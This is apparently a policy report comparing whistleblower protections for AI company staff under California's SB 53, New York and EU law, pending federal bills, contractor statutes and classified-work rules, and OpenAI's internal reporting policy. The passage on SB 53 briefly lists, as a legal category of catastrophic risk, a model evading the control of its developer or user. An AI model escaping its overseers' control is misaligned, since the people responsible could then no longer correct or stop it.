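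SB 53's separate protection applies even when no law has been broken, but it covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Gantt, a Harvard law student who compared the law with a federal proposal, points out that it is unclear who fits this description. Contractors and outside auditors are not covered. An engineer who trains models and has no safety duties would probably not qualify, but a colleague on the biological testing team would.

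The danger must also be extreme. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also happen in one of three ways:

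- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- the model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

The engineer's concern about a biological weapon fits the first of these. A model that gave terrorists excellent instructions for making conventional explosives would probably not fit any of them, even if it could kill many people. LawAI raised this example about an earlier draft, and the enacted version has the same gap. Gantt adds the example of chatbots that harm people one at a time by contributing to users' psychotic episodes.

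Because the company chose not to run the test, the result that would best show a specific danger does not exist. A member of the testing team would need other grounds for reporting a danger, such as worrying results from the previous model. The law doesn't require proof, but a general feeling that untested models are unsafe might not be enough.

Under SB 53, employees can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a supervisor or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The list leaves out journalists, private evaluators and California's Office of Emergency Services, although companies must report safety incidents to that office and members of the public may do so. An employee who reports a danger that breaks no law to that office, because it is the obvious expert body, might lose SB 53's protection. The law also bans rules and contracts that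 prevent legally protected disclosures, such as reports to the recipients on the list. Whistleblower lawyers writing for Bloomberg read this ban more broadly than its text, as covering agreements that stop employees from speaking publicly.

Large developers must also give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. Anyone who uses it must receive monthly updates on the investigation. Officers and directors must see the reports at least once a quarter, except for reports that accuse them personally. An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use this channel, which is a lower standard than reasonable cause.

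An employee who claims retaliation first has to show that the report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the company's action against them. The company then has to prove, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have taken the same action anyway for legitimate reasons. This helps employees whose managers can point to several reasons for a dismissal.

A court can also order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and must consider the chilling effect on other staff when deciding. The employee only has to show reasonable cause to believe a violation occurred, and the order stays in force during an appeal. Such an order could matter more than eventual compensation to someone who needs a salary or a work visa. SB 53 also lets successful employees recover legal fees, but the lawyers writing for Bloomberg criticise it for not explicitly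 allowing compensation for lost income or distress. Employees may be able to claim these under other laws, because SB 53 leaves existing remedies in place.

Government work can weaken all of these protections. The definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the federal government", and the act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. An employee worried about a military use of a model may therefore have less protection than one worried about its public release.

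### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Kodama and Chen describe it as similar to SB 53, but with more detailed safety frameworks and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with 15 days in California. The RAISE Act appears to contain no special protection for whistleblowers. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum, a data policy think tank, includes whistleblower protections in a general list of what the state laws require. But its detailed discussion of employee protections names only California's law and an Illinois bill, SB 315, which was then awaiting the governor's signature.

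New York staff may not need a special rule. The state's general whistleblower law, section 740 of its Labor Law, already protects employees who reasonably believe that their employer's conduct poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if that conduct is legal. It also covers independent contractors and people who refuse to take part. The engineer would be better protected under this general law than under California's law for AI companies. According to LawAI, Illinois also protects reports of substantial and specific dangers, although Sayidali and colleagues describe New York as the exception among the states.

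### The European Union

Article 87 of the EU AI Act extends the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive to breaches of the act. Kodama and Chen wrote in January 2026 that enforceable protection would start in August 2026 for employees whose contracts fall under EU law. This protection could cover an engineer in an AI company's Paris office, but generally not one in San Francisco.

The directive covers many more people than SB 53. Besides employees, it protects contractors, former staff, job applicants, volunteers and people who help someone report. To be protected, they need reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true and concerns a breach of EU law. A breach can be an unlawful act or one that defeats the purpose of the rules.

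The Paris engineer would probably meet this test. The AI Act requires companies to evaluate their most capable models and reduce the risks. Kodama and Chen put the threshold for these models at 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's. Releasing such a model in the EU without testing for an obvious biological risk, as in the example, would probably break the act. The engineer's claim would be weaker if the company kept the model off the European market.

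Under the EU directive, staff can report inside the company or go straight to a public authority, which must acknowledge the report within seven days and normally give feedback within three months. They can also go public if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger is imminent, a route that SB 53 does not protect. Once an employee shows that they made a report and then suffered harm, the employer must prove that the harm had another justified cause. Unlike in California, the employee doesn't have to show a link between the two. Member states apply the directive through their own laws, so penalties and procedures vary.

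The European AI Office supervises the companies' most capable models. Its online whistleblower tool was already open in January 2026, months before the whistleblower protections were due to start. An engineer in San Francisco could use the tool, but that would not stop a Californian employer from retaliating.

A voluntary code may help people the directive does not cover. Companies that signed the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, promised not to retaliate against anyone who gives authorities well-founded information about systemic risks from their models. The promise applies even if no law was broken and wherever the person works. Meta did not sign. Because the code is an agreement with regulators, an employee probably could not sue a company for breaking it.

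### The federal bills

Senator Chuck Grassley, two other Republicans and three Democrats introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S.1792) in May 2025, and a matching House bill (H.R.3460) followed the same day. The Senate text, U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), would protect three kinds of report: those about AI-related violations of federal law, those about security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI, and those about a "failure to appropriately respond" when AI poses a "substantial and specific danger" to national security or to public health or safety. The bill sets no minimum number of deaths for such a danger, and it is not limited to frontier companies or safety staff. Employees could report to a regulator, the Attorney General, a law enforcement agency, a member of Congress or someone with authority inside the company.

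Section 2(6) of the bill covers current and former independent contractors as well as employees, though commentators disagree on this. Sayidali and colleagues write that a later version, proposed for the annual defence bill, strengthens the original by extending protection to contractors, which implies that the original left them out.

The bill leaves out people whom the AI company does not pay. Independent evaluators often test models under a partnership agreement. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by advocates of the bill, points out that an evaluator's employee has no employment relationship with the AI company. On a plain reading, the bill would stop the evaluation organisation from firing that employee for reporting the AI company's conduct, but it would not stop the AI company from cutting off the employee's access to its models.

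The bill's phrase "failure to appropriately respond" is another weakness. Gitau and colleagues say that no other federal whistleblower law contains it, and that an employee might have to prove both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate. In the example, the company could argue that it had responded by adding a filter to block questions about pathogens. The engineer might then have to show that the filter was inadequate, which is difficult without the test that the company refused to run. The bill protects someone who reasonably but wrongly believes that the response was inadequate, so the problem may be smaller than critics fear. Still, it would be simpler to delete the phrase, as Gitau and colleagues recommend.

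Someone who suffers retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor, and could take the case to a jury in federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. A successful claimant would get reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and damages, including legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or force the claimant into arbitration first. The bill allows up to six years to sue, but the initial complaint follows the procedure of an aviation safety law that sets a 90-day deadline, which an employee could miss by waiting to see whether relations improve.

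The bill had not become law by early December 2026. PolicySoup's legislative tracking page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), still listed it in July 2026 as awaiting action by the Senate committee that handles labour matters. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, reports that twenty-two groups had urged the committee's chairman to support the bill. If it has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

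In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the defence bill for fiscal 2027. Congress passes a defence bill every year, so Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. By mid-October the full House had passed its version, while the Senate's had got only as far as the Armed Services Committee, according to Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. Congress had still not enacted the bill in early December, and both chambers would still have to accept the amendment in the final text.

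Representatives Jay Obernolte (a Republican) and Lori Trahan (a Democrat) released a much broader proposal, the Great American AI Act, as a discussion draft in June 2026. It would require safety frameworks, incident reports and outside audits. Future of Privacy Forum says the whistleblower section would protect employees who lawfully report violations of federal AI laws. Its summary does not specify whether the section would also cover contractors or reports of dangers that break no law. The draft does not include SB 53's anonymous reporting channel or its requirement to tell staff about their rights.

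The draft had not become law by December either. In July a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, took up the draft's proposals for audits and transparency reports, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

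The draft could also take protection away. It would bar states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate AI model development, and the Future of Privacy Forum expects this to affect laws such as SB 53 and RAISE most. Section 1102.5 would still apply because it is a general law, but it protects reports of illegal conduct, so it would cover less if California's safety duties disappeared. New federal duties might replace them. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, presents the draft as making leading state protections into national standards.

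Whistleblower groups oppose that exchange. In a December 2025 letter, Transparency International U.S. (2025) and others backed Grassley's bill but wrote that federal protections "must never be traded for preemption", which means overriding state law. In *Congress Should Do Something*, LawAI's Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but judged that, as written, its restrictions on the states would make it do more harm than good.

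### The example under each law

The table compares the engineer with a member of the company's biological testing team and an independent contractor. Each reports the untested model to a public body that the relevant law recognises. In the California and federal rows, the release breaks no law and no promise in the company's framework.

| Law | In force in December 2026 | Engineer | Testing team member | Contractor |
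|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank | Yes | Only if the company misled investors | Only if the company misled investors | Only if the company misled investors |
| California section 1102.5 | Yes | No | No | No |
| SB 53's separate protection | Yes | Probably not | Yes, if the danger is specific enough | No |
| New York's general law, for staff there | Yes | Yes, if the danger is specific enough | Yes, if the danger is specific enough | Yes, if the danger is specific enough |
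| EU directive, for staff there | Yes, under the AI Act's timetable | Probably | Probably | Probably |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | No | Yes, if the company's response seems inadequate | Yes, if the company's response seems inadequate | Yes, if the company's response seems inadequate |
| Great American AI Act | No | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

The defence bill amendment would probably lead to the same results as the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. If the company had promised the test in its framework, section 1102.5 would protect both employees but still not the contractor.

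### How broad protection should be

LawAI gives several reasons for limiting whistleblower protection. If the law covered every disclosure about advanced models, a company could obtain a rival's trained model by hiring someone with access to it. Developers would then have less reason to invest in research. Disclosed details of a dangerous capability could also help criminals or foreign governments reproduce it.

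These are good reasons to restrict who may receive a report, but weaker reasons to restrict which dangers it may describe. A confidential report to the Attorney General reveals little to competitors, whatever its subject. SB 53 exempts such reports from California's public records law and requires officials to consider trade secrets and national security before passing them on. LawAI suggests that a single official channel could ease companies' concerns, especially if the law protected only reports made through it. But staff who distrusted the office running it would then have no other protected way to report.

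False alarms are a better argument for a high threshold. An engineer who sees only part of a project may misjudge the danger, and an investigation just before a release is expensive even if it finds nothing. Some employees might also report a minor concern because they expect to be fired. That risk would grow if Congress adopted a proposal by Gitau and colleagues to presume that any punishment within 90 days of a report is retaliation, although employers could rebut this with evidence.

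SB 53 does not handle false alarms well, because much of its threshold concerns the size of the possible harm rather than the strength of the evidence. Strong evidence of a danger to 40 people does not qualify, while weaker evidence of a danger to 60 might. Limiting protection to safety staff is even harder to defend. Safety staff may judge risks better than other engineers, but the requirement of reasonable belief already accounts for expertise, and engineers outside the safety team are no more likely to misuse a confidential report.

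Advocates also want legal protections that apply before anyone reports. Federal auditors found in March 2026 that broad secrecy agreements discourage reporting even when courts would not enforce them, because employees do not know this. Sayidali and colleagues therefore want a rule for AI companies, like the SEC's, that would make it an offence merely to impose such an agreement. Honest companies would have to do little more than redraft some contracts.

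The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would double lost pay but does not mention shares, and courts disagree about whether unvested shares count as pay. Suppose an engineer earns $560,000 a year, half of it in shares, and wins a claim after two years without work. Doubling the lost salary alone gives $1.12 million, which equals two years of total pay. But if the shares had tripled in value, the engineer would have lost $2.24 million, and the award would cover only half of that unless the court added damages for the shares. Gitau and colleagues propose naming equity in the bill. They also want to protect visas, reports of state AI law violations, and employees who refuse orders they reasonably believe are illegal. The protection for refusing orders would not cover someone who refuses to work on a lawful but dangerous release.

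Advocates have taken different positions on whether the law should protect employees who go to the press. Ganz and Koch advise against protecting public disclosure in the US because such protection would be unprecedented there. In an analysis published the same month, Ganz, Koch, Gitau and Sayidali recommend protecting public disclosure when official channels have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious, except where the information is classified. The second position is closer to European law, but it would leave employees to judge when a channel has failed, and information released by mistake cannot be taken back.

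### Claims so far

It is unclear whether anyone has yet brought a retaliation claim under SB 53. California's Attorney General will begin publishing anonymised yearly summaries of employees' reports to the state in 2027, but these will not cover lawsuits against employers. Devin Kim's suit against xAI concerns a dismissal in September 2025, before SB 53 took effect. European staff have had at most four months to use their new protection, and nobody can yet bring a claim under the federal proposals.

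## Rules for staff on government contracts, classified work and official testing

Two federal laws on public contracts protect staff who report dangers as well as crimes. If the company in the earlier example also sold its model, untested for biological risks, to the Department of Energy, the engineer who wants to warn the authorities would be working for a federal contractor. These laws might then protect the engineer more than anything in SB 53 does.

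### The contractor statutes

Section 4701 of title 10 of the US Code covers employees of companies with contracts or grants from the Defense Department or NASA. Section 4712 of title 41 does much the same for civilian agencies. Both forbid an employer to dismiss, demote or otherwise punish an employee for disclosing what the employee reasonably believes is evidence of any of the following:

- gross mismanagement of a contract;
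- gross waste of public money;
- abuse of authority relating to a contract;
- a violation of law related to a contract;
- a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

The last item could protect the engineer. It doesn't require a broken law or a minimum number of deaths, and it isn't limited to safety staff. On a plain reading, the danger doesn't have to come from the product the government buys, because the text ties only the other four items to public contracts or funds. A court might still require a connection. In the Congressional Record (2026), Representative Burlison, who presented a bill to amend both statutes, described the danger as "related to a contract or grant". The Department of Energy buys the same model that worries the engineer, so the engineer's report should qualify on either reading.

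The employee has to tell someone on the statutory list: a member of Congress or a representative of a congressional committee, an inspector general (an agency's internal watchdog), the Government Accountability Office, an agency employee who oversees the contract, a law enforcement official, a court or grand jury, or someone at the company whose job includes dealing with misconduct. The list does not include journalists, or an agency's scientists unless they oversee the contract. If the engineer knows a weapons biologist at the department, writing to the inspector general and suggesting they consult the biologist would be safer.

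An employee who suffers retaliation has three years to complain to the inspector general, who normally has 180 days to investigate. The head of the agency then has 30 days to decide whether to order the company to reinstate the employee and pay lost wages, damages and legal costs. If the agency refuses, or has not acted within 210 days of the complaint, the employee can sue the company and ask for a jury. The burden of proof is the same as under SB 53.

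The agency head who rules on the complaint also runs the agency that wants the product. The inspector general is more independent, but the president can remove inspectors general. President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025, including the Pentagon's. A federal judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general.

Coverage may also depend on the type of agreement. OpenAI's 2025 Pentagon award, worth up to $200 million, was an "other transaction" agreement, which is legally neither a procurement contract nor a grant. Section 4701 refers to contracts and grants, so it is unclear whether it covers people working under such an agreement unless the agreement includes the protection.

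### The 2026 contractor bill

The Senate and House have each passed a bill to strengthen both statutes, but neither bill has become law. The Senate passed S. 4631, the *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2026*, on 21 May 2026, and the House passed its own version, H.R. 5578, on 20 July. The table compares the two bills with existing law.

| Issue | Existing law | Senate text | House text of July |
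|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing an unlawful order | Not mentioned | Protected | Protected |
| Reprisal requested by an official | Forbidden, unless the official had authority to order it and left the company no choice | No official has authority to request it | No official has authority to request it |
| Contract forcing the employee into arbitration | At least one appeals court has allowed it under section 4712 | Forbidden | Forbidden |
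| Work for intelligence agencies | Mostly excluded | Covered | Mostly excluded |

The rule on reprisals requested by officials addresses a danger specific to government work. A Pentagon official tired of an engineer's objections could ask the company to remove the engineer from the project, and the company might comply to keep its customer happy. Existing law forbids most such reprisals, but its exception for binding orders gives the official and the company an excuse for them. The bills would remove that exception, and agency heads could propose discipline for the official.

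The protection for refusal covers only someone who refuses an order that "would require" them to break a law, rule or regulation related to a contract or grant. The words "reasonably believes" appear only in the clause on disclosures. An engineer who refuses to connect a model to a database of Americans' phone records, in the honest but mistaken belief that this is illegal, could therefore be fired and lose the case. If the engineer instead did the work and reported it to the inspector general, the report would be protected as long as the belief was reasonable. An employee who is unsure of the law would therefore be safer reporting than refusing. Neither bill protects someone who refuses lawful work on moral grounds, the right that Google DeepMind staff have asked for.

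Both texts also count a contractor or subcontractor itself as a "protected individual". A small testing firm could then complain if the main contractor dropped it for reporting a danger. This would fill part of the gap that Gitau and colleagues found in the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, but only for evaluators working on federal contracts or grants.

The two chambers disagree mainly over intelligence work. The Senate text, as reproduced by congress.wiki (2026), deletes the intelligence exceptions from both statutes, while the House text keeps them. The National Whistleblower Center's *House Passes Strong Whistleblower Protections for Government Contractors* (2026) presents both bills as ending the exceptions, but the House text does not support this. FedManager's *Congress Approves Expanded Whistleblower Protections for Federal Contractors* correctly reports that the House bill leaves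 out intelligence contractors.

S. 4631 was not yet law on 1 December 2026. The House debated it on 30 November, and the chair announced that it had won a voice vote. Representative Grothman, who had brought the bill to the floor, then objected that too few members were present, which postponed the decision, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Two New Senators, a Permitting Rule, and a Whistleblower Bill* (2026). Members often do this to get a recorded vote, so the objection does not necessarily mean that the bill was in trouble.

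Newsroom America's *House Returns Tuesday to Take Up Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026) listed the postponed vote for the next day and described the bill "as amended". The Senate would have to accept any House changes before the president could sign the bill. It faces the same 3 January deadline as the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. This is a guess, but the House may have replaced the Senate's wording with its own July text, in which case the intelligence exceptions would remain.

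### Reports to Congress

A November 2026 executive order may discourage contractors' staff from going to Congress, one of the listed recipients. It requires contractors to report requests from Congress and to withhold material that the administration considers privileged, or risk losing their contracts (Wakeman, 2026, *White House sets limits on contractors' contacts with Congress*). Agencies can suspend companies that do not comply or debar them from new contracts (Wakeman, 2026, *Trump exec order pushes White House as gatekeeper between contractors and Congress*).

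An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so sections 4701 and 4712 should still protect an engineer who warns a member of Congress about a danger. The order reportedly concerns how companies answer Congress, and an employee who volunteers information is not answering a request. But a company that could lose all its federal business has good reason to tell staff to send every contact with Congress to its lawyers, and few engineers will know which contacts the law protects. This is a prediction, since the order was only about two weeks old in early December.

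Congress may need insiders most when companies are reluctant to answer. Koch cites a complaint from before the order that OpenAI was "refusing to tell" members of Congress about other incidents involving its agents. The order could give a contractor a legal reason to refuse, and an employee might then be the only source left.

### Qui tam suits

Qui tam suits enforce the False Claims Act, a Civil War-era law that applies to companies that knowingly make false claims for government money. "Knowingly" includes recklessly ignoring whether a claim is true. A company found liable must pay three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim.

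The employee files the lawsuit in secret and gives the evidence to the Justice Department. The department has at least 60 days to decide whether to take over the case, but the decision often takes years. The employee receives 15% to 25% of the money recovered if the department takes over the case, and 25% to 30% if it does not.

For example, suppose a contract requires a biological safety test before each delivery, and the company certifies the test without running it. If a court values the government's loss at $20 million, the company owes $60 million plus penalties. If the department takes over an engineer's case, the engineer would receive $9 million to $15 million before legal costs. The engineer in the earlier model had an expected loss of $0.8 million from retaliation. A 10% chance of a $9 million reward is worth $0.9 million, so the reward alone could justify the risk for someone who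 cared only about money.

The suit can succeed only if the false statement mattered to the government's decision to pay. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court treated an agency's continued payment after learning of a breach as strong evidence that the breach was unimportant. An agency that wants a model badly enough to keep paying despite knowing about the missing test could therefore weaken the engineer's case. Low prices would also reduce the reward. In August 2025 OpenAI offered federal agencies a year of ChatGPT for $1 each. Damages are three times the government's loss, so if an agency lost only $1, the engineer would have little to share in apart from the penalties.

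The False Claims Act also protects employees and contractors from retaliation when they try to stop a false claim, even if they never sue. They can win reinstatement and double back pay. But in 2024 a federal judge in Florida ruled that qui tam suits are unconstitutional because the people who bring them exercise government power without a proper appointment. Other courts have rejected that argument, and the Florida case went to appeal.

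### Classified work

The intelligence exceptions in sections 4701 and 4712 remove protection from a contractor's employee if the disclosure relates to an intelligence agency's activities or if the employee learned the information while working for one. The National Security Agency (NSA) is part of the Defense Department, so an engineer on a Pentagon project may fall under one of these exceptions without realising it.

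A separate, weaker law protects intelligence contractors' staff. Since 2018 it has forbidden reprisals for lawful disclosures to a few recipients, mainly inspectors general, the heads of the agencies concerned, the Director of National Intelligence and the congressional intelligence committees. It leaves enforcement to the president and does not offer the jury trial that other contractors' staff can seek.

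Classification also limits what an employee may tell people who could otherwise lawfully receive the information. Giving defence secrets to someone not entitled to receive them is a crime, and US courts have not accepted good motives as an excuse. A congressional aide may lack a clearance, and even someone with a clearance needs an official reason to know the information. An employee usually can't give classified details to a private lawyer without the government's permission.

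A 1998 law lets staff report an "urgent concern" about intelligence work to Congress. The employee first takes the complaint to the inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to pass it to the intelligence committees. The law covers serious or flagrant problems but excludes differences of opinion about public policy. An engineer who discovers that managers hid a model's tendency to misidentify people in surveillance data probably has an urgent concern, but a colleague who thinks the surveillance is unwise does not.

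The executive branch can also block this route. In 2019 the acting Director of National Intelligence at first withheld a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine, although the inspector general had found it credible. The Justice Department had advised that it did not qualify as an urgent concern. The congressional committees learned of the complaint's existence from the inspector general.

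A company sponsors its staff for security clearances, but an agency decides whether to grant or withdraw them. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a board reviewing dismissals could not reconsider the merits of a clearance decision, and courts have since largely declined to hear such disputes. Federal law forbids officials to withdraw a clearance in retaliation for a protected disclosure. A 2018 change extended this rule to contractors' staff, who can appeal only within the executive branch.

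The penalty can also extend to colleagues. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revoke the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former federal cybersecurity chief who had contradicted Trump's claims about the 2020 election. The order also suspended the clearances of people at SentinelOne, the security company where Krebs then worked, and he resigned the following week. Krebs was not reporting wrongdoing at SentinelOne, but staff at any company with classified contracts could see that one person's conflict with the president might make colleagues lose their access.

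An employer can also prompt an inquiry into an employee's clearance. Companies must report adverse information about their cleared staff to the government. If an engineer copies files to support a complaint, a hostile manager can report this as mishandling, and may be right. The government might suspend the engineer's access during the inquiry, and the company would then have no classified work to give them. To outsiders, this would look like routine security enforcement.

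Governments have strong reasons for secrecy, since a leaked description of a flaw in a military system could get soldiers killed. This justifies keeping the flaw from newspapers and uncleared evaluators, but it also makes it more important that employees can report it to someone who is cleared and independent of the programme. Inspectors general and the intelligence committees can fill that role, but they may lack staff who understand how a model was trained and tested.

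### Official testing

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release. The institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, also tests companies' models. The UK government signed broader memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025.

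The testers have technical knowledge that inspectors general may lack, and companies have acted on their findings. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI fixed within one business day. This shows that officials can tell the company about a problem and get a response, but not that an employee can safely tell officials about a problem the company has hidden.

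A testing agreement does not make a company a contractor, since the government is not buying anything or awarding a grant. Even if the company has other federal contracts, a CAISI tester who does not oversee one of them is not among the recipients section 4712 lists for protected reports. California's SB 53 may work better because it protects covered safety staff who report to a "federal authority", and CAISI probably counts as one.

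Federal law makes it a crime for officials to reveal companies' trade secrets without authorisation, which should reassure companies about cooperating. But the law doesn't hide the identity of an employee who has spoken to a tester.

In the UK, employment law protects staff who report a danger to anyone's health or safety, even if no law has been broken. A Google DeepMind employee in London qualifies for this protection most easily by reporting to the employer or to a body on an official list of "prescribed persons". The AI Security Institute was not on that list in 2025, so reports to it had to meet the stricter conditions for telling outsiders. Adding it would be a simple way to let staff raise concerns with their technical contacts there under the easier conditions. However, the institute might not seem fully independent, because the UK memoranda also cover using the companies' AI in public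 services, which makes the government a possible customer as well as a tester.

### Early access and export controls

A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Early access could make reporting a concern to an official much more useful. If the engineer reported the missing biological test on the first day of access, the government might be able to run it before the model's release.

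That benefit is inferred from the timetable. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so staff can't tell whether they may contact the officials privately or whether the officials would give the company their names.

On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that the result is a licensing system in practice.

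The action against Anthropic showed that officials can take a model off the market. An employee who warns them about a real danger has a better chance of stopping it than one who writes to an office that can only give advice. But colleagues may be more hostile to an employee whose report could cost the company 19 days of sales, as the June action did. Anthropic's staff had particular reason to doubt that officials would use a report only for safety, since the Pentagon had threatened the company earlier that year over its limits on military use. Nobody has measured whether the action made Anthropic's staff more or less willing to approach the government.

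Export controls can also restrict whom staff may tell. Under US rules, revealing controlled technology to most foreign citizens counts as an export, even within the United States. If the government controls a model's technical details, an engineer might need a licence to discuss them with a British tester or a foreign colleague. It is unclear whether the June action covered such details, and an employee who is unsure may say nothing.

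### The September 2026 accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence promised independent evaluation, which was meant to bring in people from outside both the company and the government who would listen to staff. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed it in late September 2026, and President Trump called it "morally binding", according to Koch. Earlier that month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that giving evaluators "employee-like access" was "a great idea".

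A promise that is only morally binding gives staff little legal help. If a company hires no evaluator, or hides important results from one, it breaks the accord but not necessarily any law. An employee in California who reported the broken promise would need to connect it to a legal duty. The company may have made the same promise in its safety framework, which SB 53 requires it to follow. SB 53 also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so a company that falsely claimed an evaluator had checked its biological safeguards might break the law even if its framework never mentioned evaluators.

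Employees could benefit from raising concerns with outside evaluators, who understand the systems and can ask for evidence without revealing that an employee suggested where to look. But the company usually controls the evaluators' access and may also pay them. Evaluators are not public bodies, so US whistleblower laws generally do not protect someone who gives them confidential company information.

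The accord's value to staff therefore depends on the terms each company sets. A written rule could let staff answer an evaluator's questions truthfully without asking a manager first, while still barring them from sharing material such as trained model weights or customers' data. Without one, staff have to guess what they can share without breaching confidentiality. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers soon after signing, which made that uncertainty harder to ignore.

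### Executives with government roles

In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four technology executives as part-time lieutenant colonels, including Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, and Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer. An engineer worried about a military product might find such an executive unusually well informed, but the commission alone does not make the executive a lawful recipient under section 4701. The executive would have to oversee the contract or handle misconduct for the company. An employee who objects to working for the Army at all may also hesitate to tell an executive who serves in it. There is no public evidence that any of the four has discouraged an objector.

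Elon Musk created a more serious conflict in early 2025, when he ran xAI while leading the Trump administration's drive to cut federal staff and contracts. An xAI employee who reported the company to a federal agency would have depended on officials whose jobs Musk's team might eliminate. Whether this stopped anyone from reporting is unknown, but the officials were less independent than the law assumed.

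Former officials pose less of a problem. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once led the NSA, joined OpenAI's board in 2024 and sits on the committee that oversees safety and security. His experience may help the board understand a security warning, but he no longer represents the government, so an employee who goes to him is making an internal report.

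## Company reporting channels, policies and surveys of staff

Most employees who see a problem tell someone inside the company first. According to figures in AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), about 75% of successful whistleblowers in the SEC's reward programme reported internally first, as did 95% of the people in SEC-documented retaliation cases. The two figures describe different groups, but if the 75% figure held for everyone who reports, people who told their employer first would be about six times as likely to face retaliation as those who didn't. An employer can't easily punish someone for a report to the SEC it doesn't know about.

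OpenAI and Anthropic publish policies on their reporting channels, the official routes for raising concerns. For other companies, the best evidence is what they told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce risks from advanced AI. Their answers appear in the institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025) and in the next edition of its company ratings, the *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers evidence up to 3 June 2026.

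### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy*, dated 12 January 2026, separates misconduct, such as fraud or an intentional breach of safety policy, from "AI Safety Concerns", meaning any good-faith concern that the company's technology could cause harm. The engineer in the earlier example, who objects to releasing a model untested for biological risks, has an AI safety concern. OpenAI prefers staff to raise such concerns in ordinary research and launch discussions. Employees who are uncomfortable doing that, or who think the issue needs more attention, can go to the Compliance team or use the Integrity Line, an anonymous service that Compliance manages.

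OpenAI says it cannot obtain the metadata that would identify an anonymous reporter, and Compliance can send questions through the line without learning who is answering. This protects the engineer's name, but the report's content may still narrow the source to the few people who know about the missing test.

At OpenAI, Compliance reviews a safety concern with experts to find out whether "the right decision makers" had enough information. It may take no further action if it concludes that the right people have made the decision or are making it. It may also pass the concern to senior leaders, an internal safety advisory group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says this review is not a formal investigation.

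The review therefore focuses much more on who made the decision and what they knew than on whether they were right. The two employees who warned top executives about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face attack had already reached the decision makers, so on a plain reading, Compliance could have closed their concern. OpenAI defends this approach by arguing that safety decisions often involve honest disagreement, and that a company could never release anything if each lost argument led to an investigation. That is reasonable for a dispute about the length of a test, but it gives little help to an employee who thinks the decision makers are the problem.

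For misconduct reports, OpenAI aims to send an acknowledgement within two business days and normally an update within 30 days. It may also check for retaliation 30 to 45 days after closing certain cases. For safety concerns, it promises only to tell the reporter when the review is over and sets no deadline, so someone who reports a concern about a model might not hear back until after its release. California's SB 53 requires monthly updates for the safety staff it covers, but OpenAI's policy doesn't mention these updates.

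OpenAI's policy lets staff report to any government body with the relevant authority, including Congress and California's Attorney General, without telling the company first. It lists leaks to the media as misconduct, although an appendix notes that European law sometimes protects people who go public. It does not name private evaluators among the outside authorities that staff may report to. It protects staff who refuse to take part in misconduct, but not those who refuse lawful work.

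### Anthropic

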